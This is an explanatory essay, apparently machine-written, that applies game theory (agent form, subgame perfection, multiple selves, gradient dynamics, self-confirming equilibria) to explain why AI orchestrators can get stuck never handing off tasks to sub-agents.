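# When modular AI systems fail to hand off control to later components

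## Treating a chain of AI modules as a game between parts of one system

A modular AI system consists of several components, called modules, that work on a task in turn, each making its own decisions. Many AI agents based on large language models have this form. One model, the orchestrator, receives the user's request and can finish the work itself or pass some or all of it to other models, which developers call sub-agents, executors or specialists. A handoff is a module's choice to pass control to a later module instead of finishing the task itself.

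A chain of AI modules can fail because the first module never hands off control, even though later modules might do better work. Sometimes keeping control is justified. It is more puzzling when the first module keeps control because it predicts that the later ones will act badly, since all of them are supposed to serve the same goal. Game theorists had two tools for this kind of problem decades before anyone built such systems. The agent form treats every decision point of a single decision maker as a separate player. The multiple-selves account describes people who cannot bind their own future choices. Few researchers have applied either tool to AI modules, so the theory is well established but its application to AI is often an inference.

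### Orchestrators that keep the work

*AOrchestra* (2026) describes a system in which the choice between handing off control and finishing the task is unusually clear. The main agent's two core actions are to send a sub-agent a written instruction, along with a choice of model and, optionally, some context and a set of tools, or to submit a final answer and end the task. A main agent that only ever submitted final answers would never hand off control to a sub-agent.

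Measurements have found partial failures to hand off control. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) gave an orchestrator lists of factual questions, such as the release years of five books. The orchestrator could answer each item directly or delegate it to an executor with web search, and it answered 21% of the items from memory.

Orchestrators are known to sometimes learn during training not to delegate at all. The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), on a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, calls this "serial collapse" and describes it as a local optimum (a state that no small change improves) in which the orchestrator defaults to working alone. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), also lists it as a known failure mode and places the risk at the stage of training when developers phase out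 the extra rewards for delegating. The Kimi report attributes the collapse to delayed, sparse and shifting feedback from the sub-agents. Another possible explanation, which the report does not give, is that the orchestrator has come to expect bad work from them. A two-module example can show how this would happen.

### The running example

Module A acts first. If it keeps control, it finishes the task adequately and the payoff is 1. If it hands off, module B acts either well, for a payoff of 2, or badly, for a payoff of 0. Both modules receive the same payoff, which is a reasonable assumption when developers judge the whole system by its final answer.

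Drawn as a tree, the example has two decision points and three endings. At the root, A chooses between "keep" and "hand off". The "keep" branch leads directly to an ending worth 1. The "hand off" branch leads to B's decision point, where B chooses between an ending worth 2 and one worth 0.

Whether A should hand off control depends on p, its estimate of the probability that B will act well. A handoff is worth 2p on average and keeping control is worth 1, so A should hand off when p is above one half. If p is 0.4, A expects 0.8 from a handoff and keeps control. If B would have acted well, the system gets 1 instead of 2, and B is an unreached module, one that never acts because an earlier module never hands off to it.

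### Information sets, strategies and equilibria

An information set is a group of decision points that the module deciding there cannot tell apart, given what it has observed. MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) gives the same definition for players in general. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one player is a hiring algorithm that decides whether to offer someone a job. The applicant is either hard-working or lazy, and either went to university or did not, which makes four situations. The algorithm sees only whether the applicant has a degree, so it has two information sets and must treat a hard-working graduate and a lazy one alike. In the running example, A and B each have only one decision point, which forms an information set by itself.

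A strategy specifies an action for every information set a player has. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) points out that this includes information sets the strategy itself keeps the player from reaching. This matters here because A's choice depends on what B would do if it got the task, even when A always keeps control.

With two choices for each module there are four combinations, and each has one payoff, which both modules receive:

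| | B acts well | B acts badly |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps control | 1 | 1 |
| A hands off | 2 | 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. "Hand off, act well" is an equilibrium because either module would lower the payoff by switching. "Keep control, act badly" is also an equilibrium. If A alone switches, the payoff drops from 1 to 0, and if B alone switches, it stays at 1 because B never gets to act. The other two combinations are not equilibria. A would switch from "keep control, act well" to handing off, and either module would switch from "hand off, act badly", where the payoff is 0. If B may also choose at random, there are more equilibria in which A keeps control, since A has no reason to hand off to a B that acts well half the time or less.

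So the Nash test admits both a good outcome and a mediocre one. Subgame perfection is a stricter test, which requires the choices to form a Nash equilibrium from every point where the rest of the game can stand alone, including points that play never reaches. B's decision point is one of these. There, B gets 2 for acting well and 0 for acting badly, so acting badly is a mistake. That rules out "keep control, act badly" and leaves "hand off, act well" as the only subgame-perfect outcome. The usual way to find it is backward induction, which settles the last choice first and works towards the root. B would act well, so a handoff is worth 2, and A therefore hands off.

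Hammond and colleagues write that subgame perfection rules out "non-credible" threats, which a player would not carry out if the moment came. The running example involves no threats, and B has nothing to gain from deterring A. But subgame perfection also rules out a pessimistic prediction that B would have no reason to fulfil.

### The agent form

So far A and B have been separate players. Suppose instead that one decision maker controls the whole tree. It has four strategies, worth 1, 1, 2 and 0, and it picks the one worth 2. It cannot get stuck at "keep control, act badly", because it can change both choices at once.

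The agent form removes that ability by assigning each of the single decision maker's information sets to a separate player. There are two here, the choice at the root and the choice after a handoff. Each new player has the original decision maker's payoffs, so an ending worth 2 to the original is worth 2 to each of them. The tree, the available actions and what anyone knows at each point stay the same. (In a game that already has several players, each can be split this way, and every new player inherits the payoffs of the player it came from.) The result in this case is exactly the game between A and B, with its second, worse Nash equilibrium. The split created that equilibrium, without changing any goals or reducing any module's abilities, because no single player can now change both choices together.

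Splitting one decision maker into several players does not lower the expected payoff if the players' choices are subgame-perfect. Piccione and Rubinstein state the known result that, in decision problems with perfect information, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the split game corresponds to an optimal strategy for the undivided decision maker, and every optimal course of play comes from some subgame-perfect equilibrium. The underlying principle, which they call the "no single improvement" property, is that a strategy is optimal if, at each information set, changing only the action there would not raise the expected payoff, given that play has reached that information set. This last condition matters because Nash equilibrium only requires that B could not raise the expected payoff as calculated from the start of the game, where a change by an unreached B makes no difference. A version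 of the result also holds for decision makers with imperfect information if they have perfect recall, meaning that at each decision they remember everything they knew and did earlier.

The idea of one agent per information set goes back to Harold Kuhn's *Extensive Games and the Problem of Information* (1953). Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier write in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (2021) that Kuhn introduced the agents to "personalize the interpretation" of information sets and did not make them central to his theory. The German economist Reinhard Selten used them in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (1975) to repair a definition of his own. He had proposed that definition, now called subgame perfection, in papers of 1965 and 1973 to exclude equilibria that prescribe senseless behaviour in unreached parts of a game,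 but had since found that it did not exclude all of them.

Selten also needed a different way to write games down. The usual summary, the normal form, lists only each player's complete strategies and the resulting payoffs, and he observed that it does not show which equilibria are subgame-perfect. For example, the table above would be identical for a variant in which B starts work in parallel with A, without knowing whether A will keep control, and the system discards B's answer if A does. But in this variant B has two decision points that it cannot tell apart, so no part of the game after A's choice can be treated as a separate game. As a result, "keep control, act badly" counts as subgame-perfect in the variant, though it does not in the original game.

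Selten's answer was the "agent normal form", a table with one player per information set. The table still omits the order of moves, but it separates each player's choices. Selten could therefore test each choice against a small chance that the others go wrong (a tremble), so that even a choice that play would otherwise never reach counts. He proved that every finite game with perfect recall has at least one equilibrium that passes this stricter test.

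### Multiple selves

Economists developed a similar picture. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) considered a person who has a fixed stock of goods to consume over several years and gives less weight to later pleasures. He found that this person, if free to reconsider later, would generally not stick to the plan that looks best today.

Suppose a person gives a pleasure a weight of 1 if it comes now, 0.5 if it is a year away, and 0.4 if it is two years away. When the person plans in 1956, 1957 has a weight of 0.5 and 1958 has a weight of 0.4, so 1957 matters 1.25 times as much. When 1957 arrives, the weights are 1 and 0.5, so 1957 matters twice as much. The person now wants to consume more in 1957 than planned, although nothing unexpected has happened. The conflict disappears only if the weight shrinks by the same factor each year, so that the weight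 at distance t is kᵗ for some constant k. If k is one half, 1957 matters twice as much as 1958 whether the person looks from 1956 or from 1957. Strotz called this the harmony case and doubted that most people naturally discount this way.

In his account, the person over time is "an infinity of individuals", each in charge of only the present moment. He compared them to a family of brothers in which the eldest decides each year how to divide the income from an estate, knowing that he will be the next to die and that another brother will then decide. The present self can try to bind the later selves, or choose the best plan that they will actually follow. The second option is sophisticated rather than naive planning, and it requires correctly predicting what the later selves will do.

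The agent form and the multiple-selves view both split one decision maker into a series of members who each control one choice. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Strotz with the framework when they set out the split game. Strotz's selves disagree because each weighs the years from its own position in time, whereas the players of an agent form all have the same payoffs and so cannot disagree about which ending is best. If they do badly, the cause is their expectations, their knowledge or their execution. This distinction matters to an engineer because, when B's payoffs are copies of A's, a correct expectation by A and a sensible choice by B are enough to reach 2. When B's payoffs differ, A may be right to expect B to act in a way that is bad by A's payoffs.

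### How well the model fits AI modules

When the agent is a human being, the separate selves are a modelling device, and Piccione and Rubinstein call them "hypothetical". A modular AI system is actually divided into parts, and in three respects this division is at least as literal as any in Strotz.

Developers can train and prompt the modules separately. The Kimi team updated only the orchestrator, keeping the sub-agents frozen at earlier checkpoints (saved versions of a model) and treating their output as part of the environment. In the personal assistant described in *SemaClaw* (2026), each sub-agent has its own persona, system prompt and workflow settings. The orchestrator describes a task in ordinary language, and the sub-agent interprets the description according to its persona.

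Modules often have different information. Stojanovska and colleagues used the same underlying model for orchestrator and executor, but each executor started with an empty context and returned only its final answer. When asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, one orchestrator requested the release year of a song with that title. The executor correctly answered 2015, but the system got the original question wrong. Information was also lost when executors returned their answers. When a website refused access, a single agent doing its own searches answered about 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 54% when the orchestrator had to delegate and 52% when delegation was optional. Two copies of one model can therefore be separate players in the game, because each has information the other lacks.

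An older reading of the theory fits these systems even better. Piccione and Rubinstein attribute to Isbell (1957) the idea that the decision maker is an organisation of many agents with the same interests, who act at different times on instructions given beforehand. The organisation may lose track of its past because it has to keep the instructions simple, or because its agents communicate poorly. An orchestrator and its sub-agents fit this description fairly well, with system prompts as the instructions.

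Game theory is a looser fit for how modules choose. It assumes that a player picks the action with the highest expected payoff, which a language model may not do. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes a prompt with rules against delegating urgent work that the next step depends on and subtasks that are "too difficult to delegate well". The instructions in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for sub-agent delegation, let a special section of the prompt override the main agent's own judgment about when to delegate. An orchestrator that obeys such rules will keep or release control regardless of what the sub-agent would do on that occasion. The rule about subtasks "too difficult to delegate well" does seem to be a forecast that the sub-agent will act badly, but the expectation is the developer's, formed once and applied to every task. Saying that module A "expects"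 B to act badly should therefore mean only that A chooses as it would if it had a low estimate of B.

There is little direct evidence that orchestrators distrust the executor. Stojanovska and colleagues quote an orchestrator that received the correct publication year of a book, 2016, recalled it as 2022, and concluded, "Subagent is wrong." But orchestrators challenged correct answers in only 0.2 to 0.3% of cases. They sent the task out again after a correct answer far more often, in 6.4% of cases for facts from before the models' training cutoff and 8.8% for later facts. Repeating the task could reflect distrust, or it could be a habit that doesn't depend on any estimate of the executor's reliability.

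Refusing to hand off is not always a failure. In the same experiments, a single agent with its own search tool averaged 0.77 accuracy on older facts and 0.75 on newer ones, while forced delegation scored 0.77 and 0.66. On those averages, an orchestrator that could search for itself would have done better to keep the newer questions. The orchestrators in the delegation setups had no search tool, so when they kept control they had to rely on memory, which scored 0.53 on older facts and 0.01 on newer ones. Letting them keep control lowered average accuracy by two or three points compared with forced delegation. These figures come from four 2025 models that newer ones have since overtaken, so the sizes of the differences may have changed. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about long tasks, finding that sub-agents tend to help when the work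 falls into loosely connected parts and that a single agent often does better when the steps depend closely on one another. In the running example, the payoffs 1, 2 and 0 are an assumption about the task, and in some real tasks keeping control is worth more than even a well-executed handoff.

### Five reasons to expect bad conduct

Even when a good handoff would be worth more, A's estimate of B may be low for several reasons. These all produce the same visible behaviour in A but need different fixes.

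- The expectation may support itself: A keeps control because B would act badly, and B's bad choice costs nothing as long as A keeps control.
- Poor training may have left B with a bad habit, for instance because B got little practice on the tasks that A never passed on.
- B may have different goals, so that the action A regards as bad is the one B prefers.
- B may have the right goal and the right plan and still make real errors at some rate.
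- B may be missing information about the task or about earlier steps, and so be unable to tell which action is the good one.

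## How modules with the same goal get stuck at the first step

A self-supporting expectation can stop a handoff even when both modules have the same goal, B can act well, and neither lacks information. A's reasoning can also be sound, since A is right to keep control if B really would act badly.

### Why neither module gains by changing alone

Let h be the probability that A hands off, and q the probability that B acts well if it gets the task. The system gets 1 with probability 1 − h and 2 with probability hq, so its expected payoff is

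1 − h + 2hq = 1 + h(2q − 1).

The stuck profile is "keep control, act badly", where h and q are both 0 (a profile is a list with one choice for each player). By the formula, this is a Nash equilibrium of the agent form. When q is 0, the payoff is 1 − h, so A does best by never handing off. When h is 0, the payoff is 1 for every q, so B cannot gain by changing q.

B's half of this argument holds for any unreached module. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, use the general fact in one of their proofs: if play never arrives at an information set, the agent there gets the same payoff from every action. While A keeps control, then, the later modules can have any policy at all, and the result is an equilibrium whenever those policies would make a handoff worth 1 or less. Longer chains leave more room for this. Suppose three modules follow A, all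 three must act well for the system to get 2, and one bad action brings the payoff down to 0. There are eight combinations of later conduct, and seven of them make A right to keep control. (This counts equilibria and does not show how likely each one is.)

The loss can also be much larger than in the running example. If A's own work is worth 0.01 instead of 1, keeping control is still better than a handoff worth 0, and the system gets 0.01 when it could have gotten 2.

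Lambert and colleagues use the running example's tree, with the same payoffs of 1, 2 and 0, to show that an equilibrium of the agent form need not be an equilibrium of the original game.

A gradual search for improvements can also stop at the stuck profile. At that point, raising h changes the payoff at a rate of 2q − 1, which is −1, and raising q changes it at a rate of 2h, which is 0. No small adjustment helps, and mathematicians call such a point a first-order optimum. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) design algorithms to find first-order optima because finding the best strategy is NP-hard when a decision maker forgets things (nobody knows an efficient method that works in general). On their 61 test problems, a family of algorithms called regret matching often reached higher payoffs than gradient descent, so first-order optima can differ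 a good deal in quality. The running example has a poor first-order optimum even though, unlike those problems, it involves no forgetting. Whether real training ends up at such a point depends on how the modules learn.

### Why the stuck profile fails the stricter test

Subgame perfection rules out the stuck profile because it requires B's choice to be optimal in the game that starts at that choice, where acting badly yields a payoff of 0 instead of 2.

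*Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) applies the same idea to a single decision maker. In its example, a person can take scones or go on to a second stage and choose between cake and ice cream. Suppose the person plans to refuse the scones and then choose ice cream. The plan is "subtree perfect" if the person would also choose ice cream when offered only cake and ice cream from the start. The second-stage choice should not depend on the larger problem around it.

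B's policy in the stuck profile fails this test too. This suggests that developers should evaluate a later module by itself, on the tasks it would get after a handoff, even if the current system never sends it any.

### Proof that backward induction finds the best plan

In a finite game where all modules share one payoff and each knows every earlier move, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the system the highest possible expected payoff. The proof works backward from the end of the game to the first move.

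For any point x in the tree, let V(x) be the highest expected payoff from x onwards if one planner chose for all the remaining modules. The claim is that, in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, play from x has an expected payoff of V(x).

The claim is true at an ending because there is nothing left to choose. For an earlier point x, we can assume the claim is true for every point that can come directly after x, because a subgame-perfect equilibrium remains subgame-perfect in each later part of the game.

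If chance decides what happens at x, for instance whether a website responds, the value of x is the average of the values of the points that follow. This is true both in the equilibrium and for the planner, who can choose separately after each outcome because everyone sees the outcome. The claim therefore holds at x.

If a module decides at x, each of its actions leads to a point y worth V(y). Since the module's payoff is the system's payoff, it would gain by switching actions, with all other choices unchanged, if it were not already getting the largest V(y). In equilibrium, then, play from x is worth the largest V(y). The planner can do no better, because it must also choose an action at x and can get at most V(y) after it. Choosing at random would only average these values. So play from x is worth V(x), and repeating this step back to the root completes the proof.

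A bad policy in the last module of a chain can make it correct for earlier modules not to hand off control. Suppose module A can finish the task for a reward of 1 or hand off to module B. B can finish it for a reward of 0.5 or hand off to module C, which gets 2 by acting well and 0 by acting badly. If C would act badly, B should finish the task rather than hand off, because 0.5 is better than 0. A should then finish the task itself, because 1 is better than 0.5. Only C could do better by changing its action at its own decision point. If C's policy changes to acting well, B should hand off to C, and then A should hand off to B.

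By the theorem, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is optimal, but not every optimal plan is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because an optimal plan can contain bad instructions for modules that never act. If keeping control were worth 3 in the running example, "keep control, act badly" would be an optimal plan, since no handoff could be worth more than 3, even though the later module would fail if it received control.

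### Checking one decision at a time

The proof changes only one action at each step, but the resulting plan beats every alternative, including those that change many actions together. This is the "no single improvement" (or one-deviation) property that Piccione and Rubinstein describe. The stuck profile does not contradict it, because B's switch to acting well adds 2, measured from B's own decision point.

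Subgame perfection can fail to rule out bad choices when modules lack some information, so Piccione and Rubinstein use sequential equilibrium instead. In a sequential equilibrium, each player also has beliefs, which assign a probability to each point in the information set where it acts. Its action must be the best one given those beliefs, and the beliefs must be consistent with the strategies in use. For example, if neither A nor B can tell whether a document is out of date, B has to act on the probability that it is.

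Piccione and Rubinstein, citing Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth (1993), report that with perfect recall, the sequential equilibria of the agent form lead to the same probabilities over endings as the optimal strategies do.

Lambert and colleagues prove a closely related result, and their proof shows why perfect recall matters. Suppose a player at some information set could gain at most 0.01 by changing only its current action, and at most 0.02 by rewriting its whole plan from whichever of its information sets comes next. Then it could gain at most 0.03 by rewriting its whole plan from the current information set. With perfect recall, at most one of the possible next information sets comes up in any run, so their probabilities add up to at most 1 and the later gain cannot exceed the largest of the separate gains. Applying the bound repeatedly shows that if each of ten modules in a chain is within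 0.01 of its best action, the system is within 0.1 of its best plan. Each module must be within 0.01 at every decision point, including those the system currently never visits.

### What the guarantee depends on

The modules must share payoffs. The proof uses this where a module's own gain is also the system's gain.

The system must also have perfect recall. Piccione and Rubinstein give an example in which a decision maker forgets its own first move, and an inferior plan then passes the check at every decision. This kind of failure needs separate treatment.

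Expectations about unreached points must also be correct. In the stuck profile, A correctly predicts that B would act badly, so B's policy is at fault. A could also keep control because it wrongly predicts that B would act badly. This second case is not a Nash equilibrium, since A would gain by handing off. But both cases produce the same records, in which A finishes the task every time for a payoff of 1, and nothing in those records contradicts A's prediction. A developer would have to call B directly to find out which module needs repair.

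The analysis also assumes that the modules maximise expected utility. Huntley and Troffaes note that planning everything in advance and choosing point by point are equivalent for a decision maker who does this, but that the equivalence can fail under other rules of choice. Language models may well follow such other rules.

### How better memory can add a worse equilibrium

The same problem can appear when developers improve a system. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) compares what a player gets with perfect recall to what it gets without, and calls the ratio the value of recall. The paper proves that a player with no opponents never loses by remembering more if it chooses an optimal strategy, since it can always ignore what it remembers. But in the worst equilibrium of the agent form, remembering more can leave the player worse off.

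Their counterexample has a player who chooses L or R twice. The following payoffs reproduce it, where ε is a positive number that can be as small as one likes:

| First choice | Second choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| L | L | 1 |
| L | R | 0 |
| R | L | ε |
| R | R | 0 |

Suppose the player forgets its first choice before making the second. It then has one information set for each choice and visits both in every run. At the second, L is better whatever the first choice was, because R always leads to 0. Since the second choice will be L, the first should be L too, because that yields 1 instead of ε, so "always L" is the only equilibrium.

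If the player remembers the first choice, the second information set splits into two, one after L and one after R. "Always L" is still an equilibrium with a payoff of 1, but there is now another. In this one, the player chooses R first and then L, for a payoff of ε, but would choose R after L. Changing the first choice to L would give 0, because the player would then choose R. Changing the choice after R would also give 0. Changing the choice after L makes no difference, because the player never gets there. No single change raises the payoff, so the worst equilibrium payoff has fallen from 1 to ε.

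Applying this example to AI systems requires only a small inference. Suppose module A chooses a method for the first half of a task and module B completes the second half. If B never learns which method A used, it has one policy, which it uses in every run. If developers start passing B a record of A's work, B can have a separate policy for each method. B's policy for the better method may then be bad, and this never shows up in a run because A has settled on the worse method. In the agent form, the two policies belong to two players, one of which is a module that is never reached.

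Berker and colleagues describe the problem as one of "the chicken or the egg". The bad choice after L breaks no rule because the player never chooses L, and never choosing L breaks no rule because the choice after it is bad. The running example has the same structure, with A's decision to keep control corresponding to the first R.

### Ruling out the bad equilibria

To break this circle, Berker and colleagues accept only strategies that still make sense when the player has some chance of reaching each decision point. They propose one condition for this, EDT-Nash, and use another, CDT-Nash, which Lambert and colleagues introduced as "multiselves Nash equilibrium". The abbreviations refer to evidential and causal decision theory, two accounts of how to evaluate a choice. The two conditions differ only if a player can reach the same information set more than once in one run, which never happens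 in the running example.

EDT-Nash is defined using a sequence of strategies that approaches the strategy under examination, where each strategy in the sequence gives every action some positive probability. For each of these strategies, the largest gain from changing only the action at an information set is divided by the probability of reaching that set. EDT-Nash requires this ratio to shrink to zero at every information set as the sequence approaches its limit.

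The division matters because, without it, a bad policy for B would pass when A rarely hands off. Suppose A hands off with probability 0.01 and B acts well with probability 0.01. If B switched to always acting well, the expected payoff at the root would rise by 0.01 × 0.99 × 2 = 0.0198, and this gain approaches 0 as both probabilities shrink. Dividing the gain by the 0.01 probability of reaching B gives 1.98, which approaches 2 as they shrink, so B's bad policy fails.

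A strategy may also qualify indirectly, by leading to the same course of play as another strategy that passes. The stuck profile does not qualify this way, because the only other strategy with the same course of play is "keep control, act well", and there A would gain by handing off. If keeping control is worth 3, however, "keep control, act badly" does qualify, because it leads to the same play as "keep control, act well", which is then optimal. The condition protects the system's payoff but does not restrict how an unreached module would behave.

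CDT-Nash is defined the same way, except that it allows a change on only one visit and divides by the expected number of visits. Lambert and colleagues call their own definition "somewhat contrived". In a Nash equilibrium, a player chooses a whole plan at the start, which fits awkwardly with an approach in which each part of the player controls only one action.

For a single player with perfect recall, a strategy satisfies each condition exactly when it is optimal. This rules out the equilibrium worth ε, so gaining perfect recall can no longer lower the payoff. But Berker and colleagues found that a worse EDT-Nash equilibrium can still appear when memory improves only partially.

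The conditions remove the stuck profile only if the whole chain is treated as a single player. If A and B count as separate players, the definitions allow only one player's strategy to vary at a time. As long as A keeps control, no change to B's policy brings B into play. In games between several players with perfect recall, both conditions reduce to ordinary Nash equilibrium, and the stuck profile is one. Sequential equilibrium still excludes it, because there the strategies of all players vary together. In practice, developers learn nothing about B by trying out different versions of it in a system where A never hands off.

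### Would competent modules hold such expectations?

One may object that none of this could happen to competent modules, because B can detect that 2 is more than 0 and A can detect that B has done so, so A has no reason to expect B to act badly.

But an equilibrium can require rational choices at the points that play reaches and still allow irrational ones elsewhere. *Sequential irrationality and perfect equilibria*, a set of lecture notes by Farina (2024), illustrates this with a card game. The first player can either end the game or offer the second player $1,000 for correctly guessing whether the top card of a shuffled deck is the ace of spades. The first player should end the game, and does in every Nash equilibrium. The second player then never gets to guess, so any guess is compatible with equilibrium, including "ace of spades". If the first player made the offer by mistake, guessing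 "ace of spades" would earn about $19 on average, while guessing "not the ace of spades" would earn about $981. A player who blindly follows an equilibrium strategy computed in advance could make either guess.

A stronger version of the objection is that acting badly is what game theorists call weakly dominated for B, meaning it is never better than acting well and is worse if A hands off. A competent module might avoid such actions even at points it does not expect to reach. That would be enough in the running example, because B would then have to act well.

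Ruling out dominated actions is not always enough in longer games. Farina's second version of the card game lets the first player hand over the $1,000 even after a wrong guess. "Ace of spades" is then no longer dominated, because the first player might hand over the money only after that guess. A chain with shared payoffs can have the same problem. Suppose B's good action passes the task to module D, which can get 2 or 0, and B's bad action passes it to module C, which can get 0.5 or 0. If D would choose badly and C would choose well, B's bad action yields 0.5 and its good action yields 0, so the bad action is not dominated. To exclude it, we also have to require that D would choose well, even though play may never reach D. Applying that requirement backward from the end of the chain is backward induction again, which requires more than good choices at the points where modules actually act.

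The objection is strong when modules work out what to do after they receive a task. A capable language model that gets a clear request will often do this, and if A can rely on the next module to do so, A should hand off. In a chain of three, A must also expect B to predict C correctly, so doubt about one module can be enough to justify keeping control. The objection is much weaker when a module acts mainly from habits formed in training, because good results on the tasks it has received are poor evidence of how it will handle tasks that no earlier module has ever passed to it.

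## How training keeps an unused module bad

A module may do badly at tasks it has never received, and training often gives it no chance to improve. When developers train A and B together on the system's payoff, B learns only from the runs in which it acts. While B is still poor, the same training teaches A to hand off less often. Whether the system ends up using B depends on whether B improves faster than A learns not to hand off.

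### A model with two probabilities

Let p now stand for A's handoff probability (the equilibrium analysis called it h), and let q again be the probability that B acts well. The expected payoff is still

U = (1 − p) + 2pq.

Suppose the developers use gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves each probability in the direction that raises U, at a speed equal to the slope of U in that direction. The slopes are the same as in the equilibrium analysis:

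- for p: 2q − 1
- for q: 2p.

When q is below one half, the slope for p is negative, so A learns to hand off less. The slope for q is the 2 points at stake in B's choice multiplied by the probability that B gets to make it. This slope is 2 if A always hands off, but only 0.02 if A hands off once in a hundred runs, so B learns a hundredth as fast. If A never hands off (p = 0), the slope is zero and B does not learn.

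A's slope has no such factor, so A can learn at full speed to stop using B, while B gets less and less training and improves more and more slowly.

### Which starting points lead to a handoff

Adding the two slopes gives the speed at which p + q changes:

(2q − 1) + 2p = 2(p + q − ½).

If p + q starts above one half, it keeps growing. If it starts below one half, it keeps shrinking, and it can never cross from one side to the other. So when q starts below one half, the system learns the handoff only if p + q starts above one half. (When q starts above one half, p rises from the beginning and there is no difficulty.)

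Gradient ascent leaves p² − q² + q unchanged until p or q reaches 0 or 1, which determines the exact curve each path follows. The rate of change of this quantity is 2p times that of p, plus (1 − 2q) times that of q. This equals 2p(2q − 1) + (1 − 2q)2p, which is zero.

Suppose both probabilities start at 0.2. The conserved quantity is then 0.04 − 0.04 + 0.2 = 0.2. When p reaches 0, q − q² = 0.2, so q ≈ 0.28. Training stops there because A doesn't benefit from handing off to a module that acts well 28% of the time, and B can't improve without handoffs.

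If p starts at 0.2 and q at 0.4, the conserved quantity is 0.28. A still hands off less at first, but when q reaches 0.5, p² is 0.28 − 0.25 = 0.03, so p has only fallen to about 0.17. From then on, both probabilities rise. When p reaches about 0.53, B acts well every time, and A then moves to handing off in every run.

| Start | Payoff at start | End | Payoff at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2, q = 0.2 | 0.88 | p = 0, q ≈ 0.28 | 1 |
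| p = 0.2, q = 0.4 | 0.96 | p = 1, q = 1 | 2 |

The failed run would look like a success on a training chart. Its payoff rises steadily from 0.88 to 1 and then levels off, and even B is slightly better at the end than at the start. A developer who did not know that a payoff of 2 was possible would have no reason to suspect a problem.

In the model, it is also hard to add a new sub-agent to an orchestrator that has learned to work alone. If the orchestrator tries the sub-agent in only 1% of runs, the sub-agent's actions must be good more than 49% of the time from the start.

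### How the boundary depends on the training method

The line p + q = ½ is specific to this version of the model, in which training adjusts both probabilities directly and at the same rate. If B learns four times as fast as A, training succeeds under a weaker condition, p + q/2 > ¼ at the start, which the starting point (0.2, 0.2) meets. If B does not learn at all, p makes no difference, and A learns to hand off only if q is already above ½.

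Neural networks usually adjust probabilities indirectly. Training changes an underlying number, called a logit, which the network converts into a probability between 0 and 1. Changes in the probability become very slow near 0 and 1, so A never stops handing off completely. In this version, the conserved quantity is

ln(p/(1 − p)) + 1/(1 − p) − 1/(2q(1 − q)).

p cannot fall to 0, because the first term would have to go to minus infinity, and the last term stays finite while q climbs from its starting value to one half. Every start with both probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 eventually leads to the full handoff. For example, from (0.2, 0.2), p dips to about 0.09 and then recovers.

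But recovery can be very slow. From (0.05, 0.05), p falls to about 1 in 90,000 before B becomes good enough, which takes thousands of times as long as it does from (0.2, 0.2). In real training, developers also have to estimate the slopes from a limited number of sampled runs. With one handoff in 90,000 runs, they would have almost no data for estimating B's slope. They would probably have stopped training long before then, so in practice a slow enough recovery looks the same as a permanent failure.

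This analysis uses only two numbers, whereas an orchestrator based on a language model has a different probability of delegating for each task, and practice on one kind of task can improve a sub-agent at another. In such systems, it still seems likely that disuse slows learning and poor performance causes disuse, but the exact boundary seems unlikely to carry over.

### Value from the start and value on arrival

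B learns slowly because the training signal measures its choice by the effect on the whole system's expected payoff. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this measure with an alternative, using an example in which a player goes left or right twice and remembers the first move. Going right twice pays 2, going left twice pays 1, and going once each way pays 0. The player plans to go right both times but goes left at the first step with a small probability ε. The two measures differ in how much weight they give to what the player would do after that unintended left.

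If the player is already there, going left again would give a payoff of 1 and going right would give 0, so the incentive to change the plan is 1. The paper calls this value on arrival the *de se* perspective. Before the game begins, the same change is worth only ε, because the player so rarely gets there. This value from the start is the *ex ante* perspective. In the learning model, B's slope is 2p from the start and 2 on arrival.

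Tewolde and Zhang argue that value from the start suits AI agents and teams better, since such an agent should care about its effect on overall performance. Value on arrival may suit humans better, because they care about their present selves. Value from the start also requires no assumptions about unreached information sets, because choices there do not affect it, whereas value on arrival requires a belief about how the player got to a place it could not have reached, and its formula there divides by a probability of zero.

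This argument is convincing for judging a finished system, because a bad B does no harm if A never uses it. But as a training signal, value from the start gives almost no weight to the skill that would make B worth using. If B's slope were always 2, the start at (0.2, 0.2) would lead to the full handoff even when training adjusts the probabilities directly, since q would pass one half when p had fallen only to 0.155. The EDT-Nash condition makes the same correction by dividing B's possible gain by the probability of reaching B. Even with this correction, developers need runs in which B acts to estimate value on arrival, so they must send B tasks that A would have kept. A later section on training orders and forced handoffs examines this among other repairs.

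### Beliefs about a module that nobody tries

Suppose now that B is good, perhaps because the developers have replaced it with a better model, but A still keeps control because it expects B to fail. Fudenberg and Levine's *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993) provides the standard concept for this situation. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player makes the best choices given its beliefs, and those beliefs agree with everything it observes during play. The beliefs may still be wrong about parts of the game that play never reaches. A Nash equilibrium also requires each player to be right about what the others would do in those parts.

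"Keep control" together with a B that would act well is therefore self-confirming, though it is not a Nash equilibrium.

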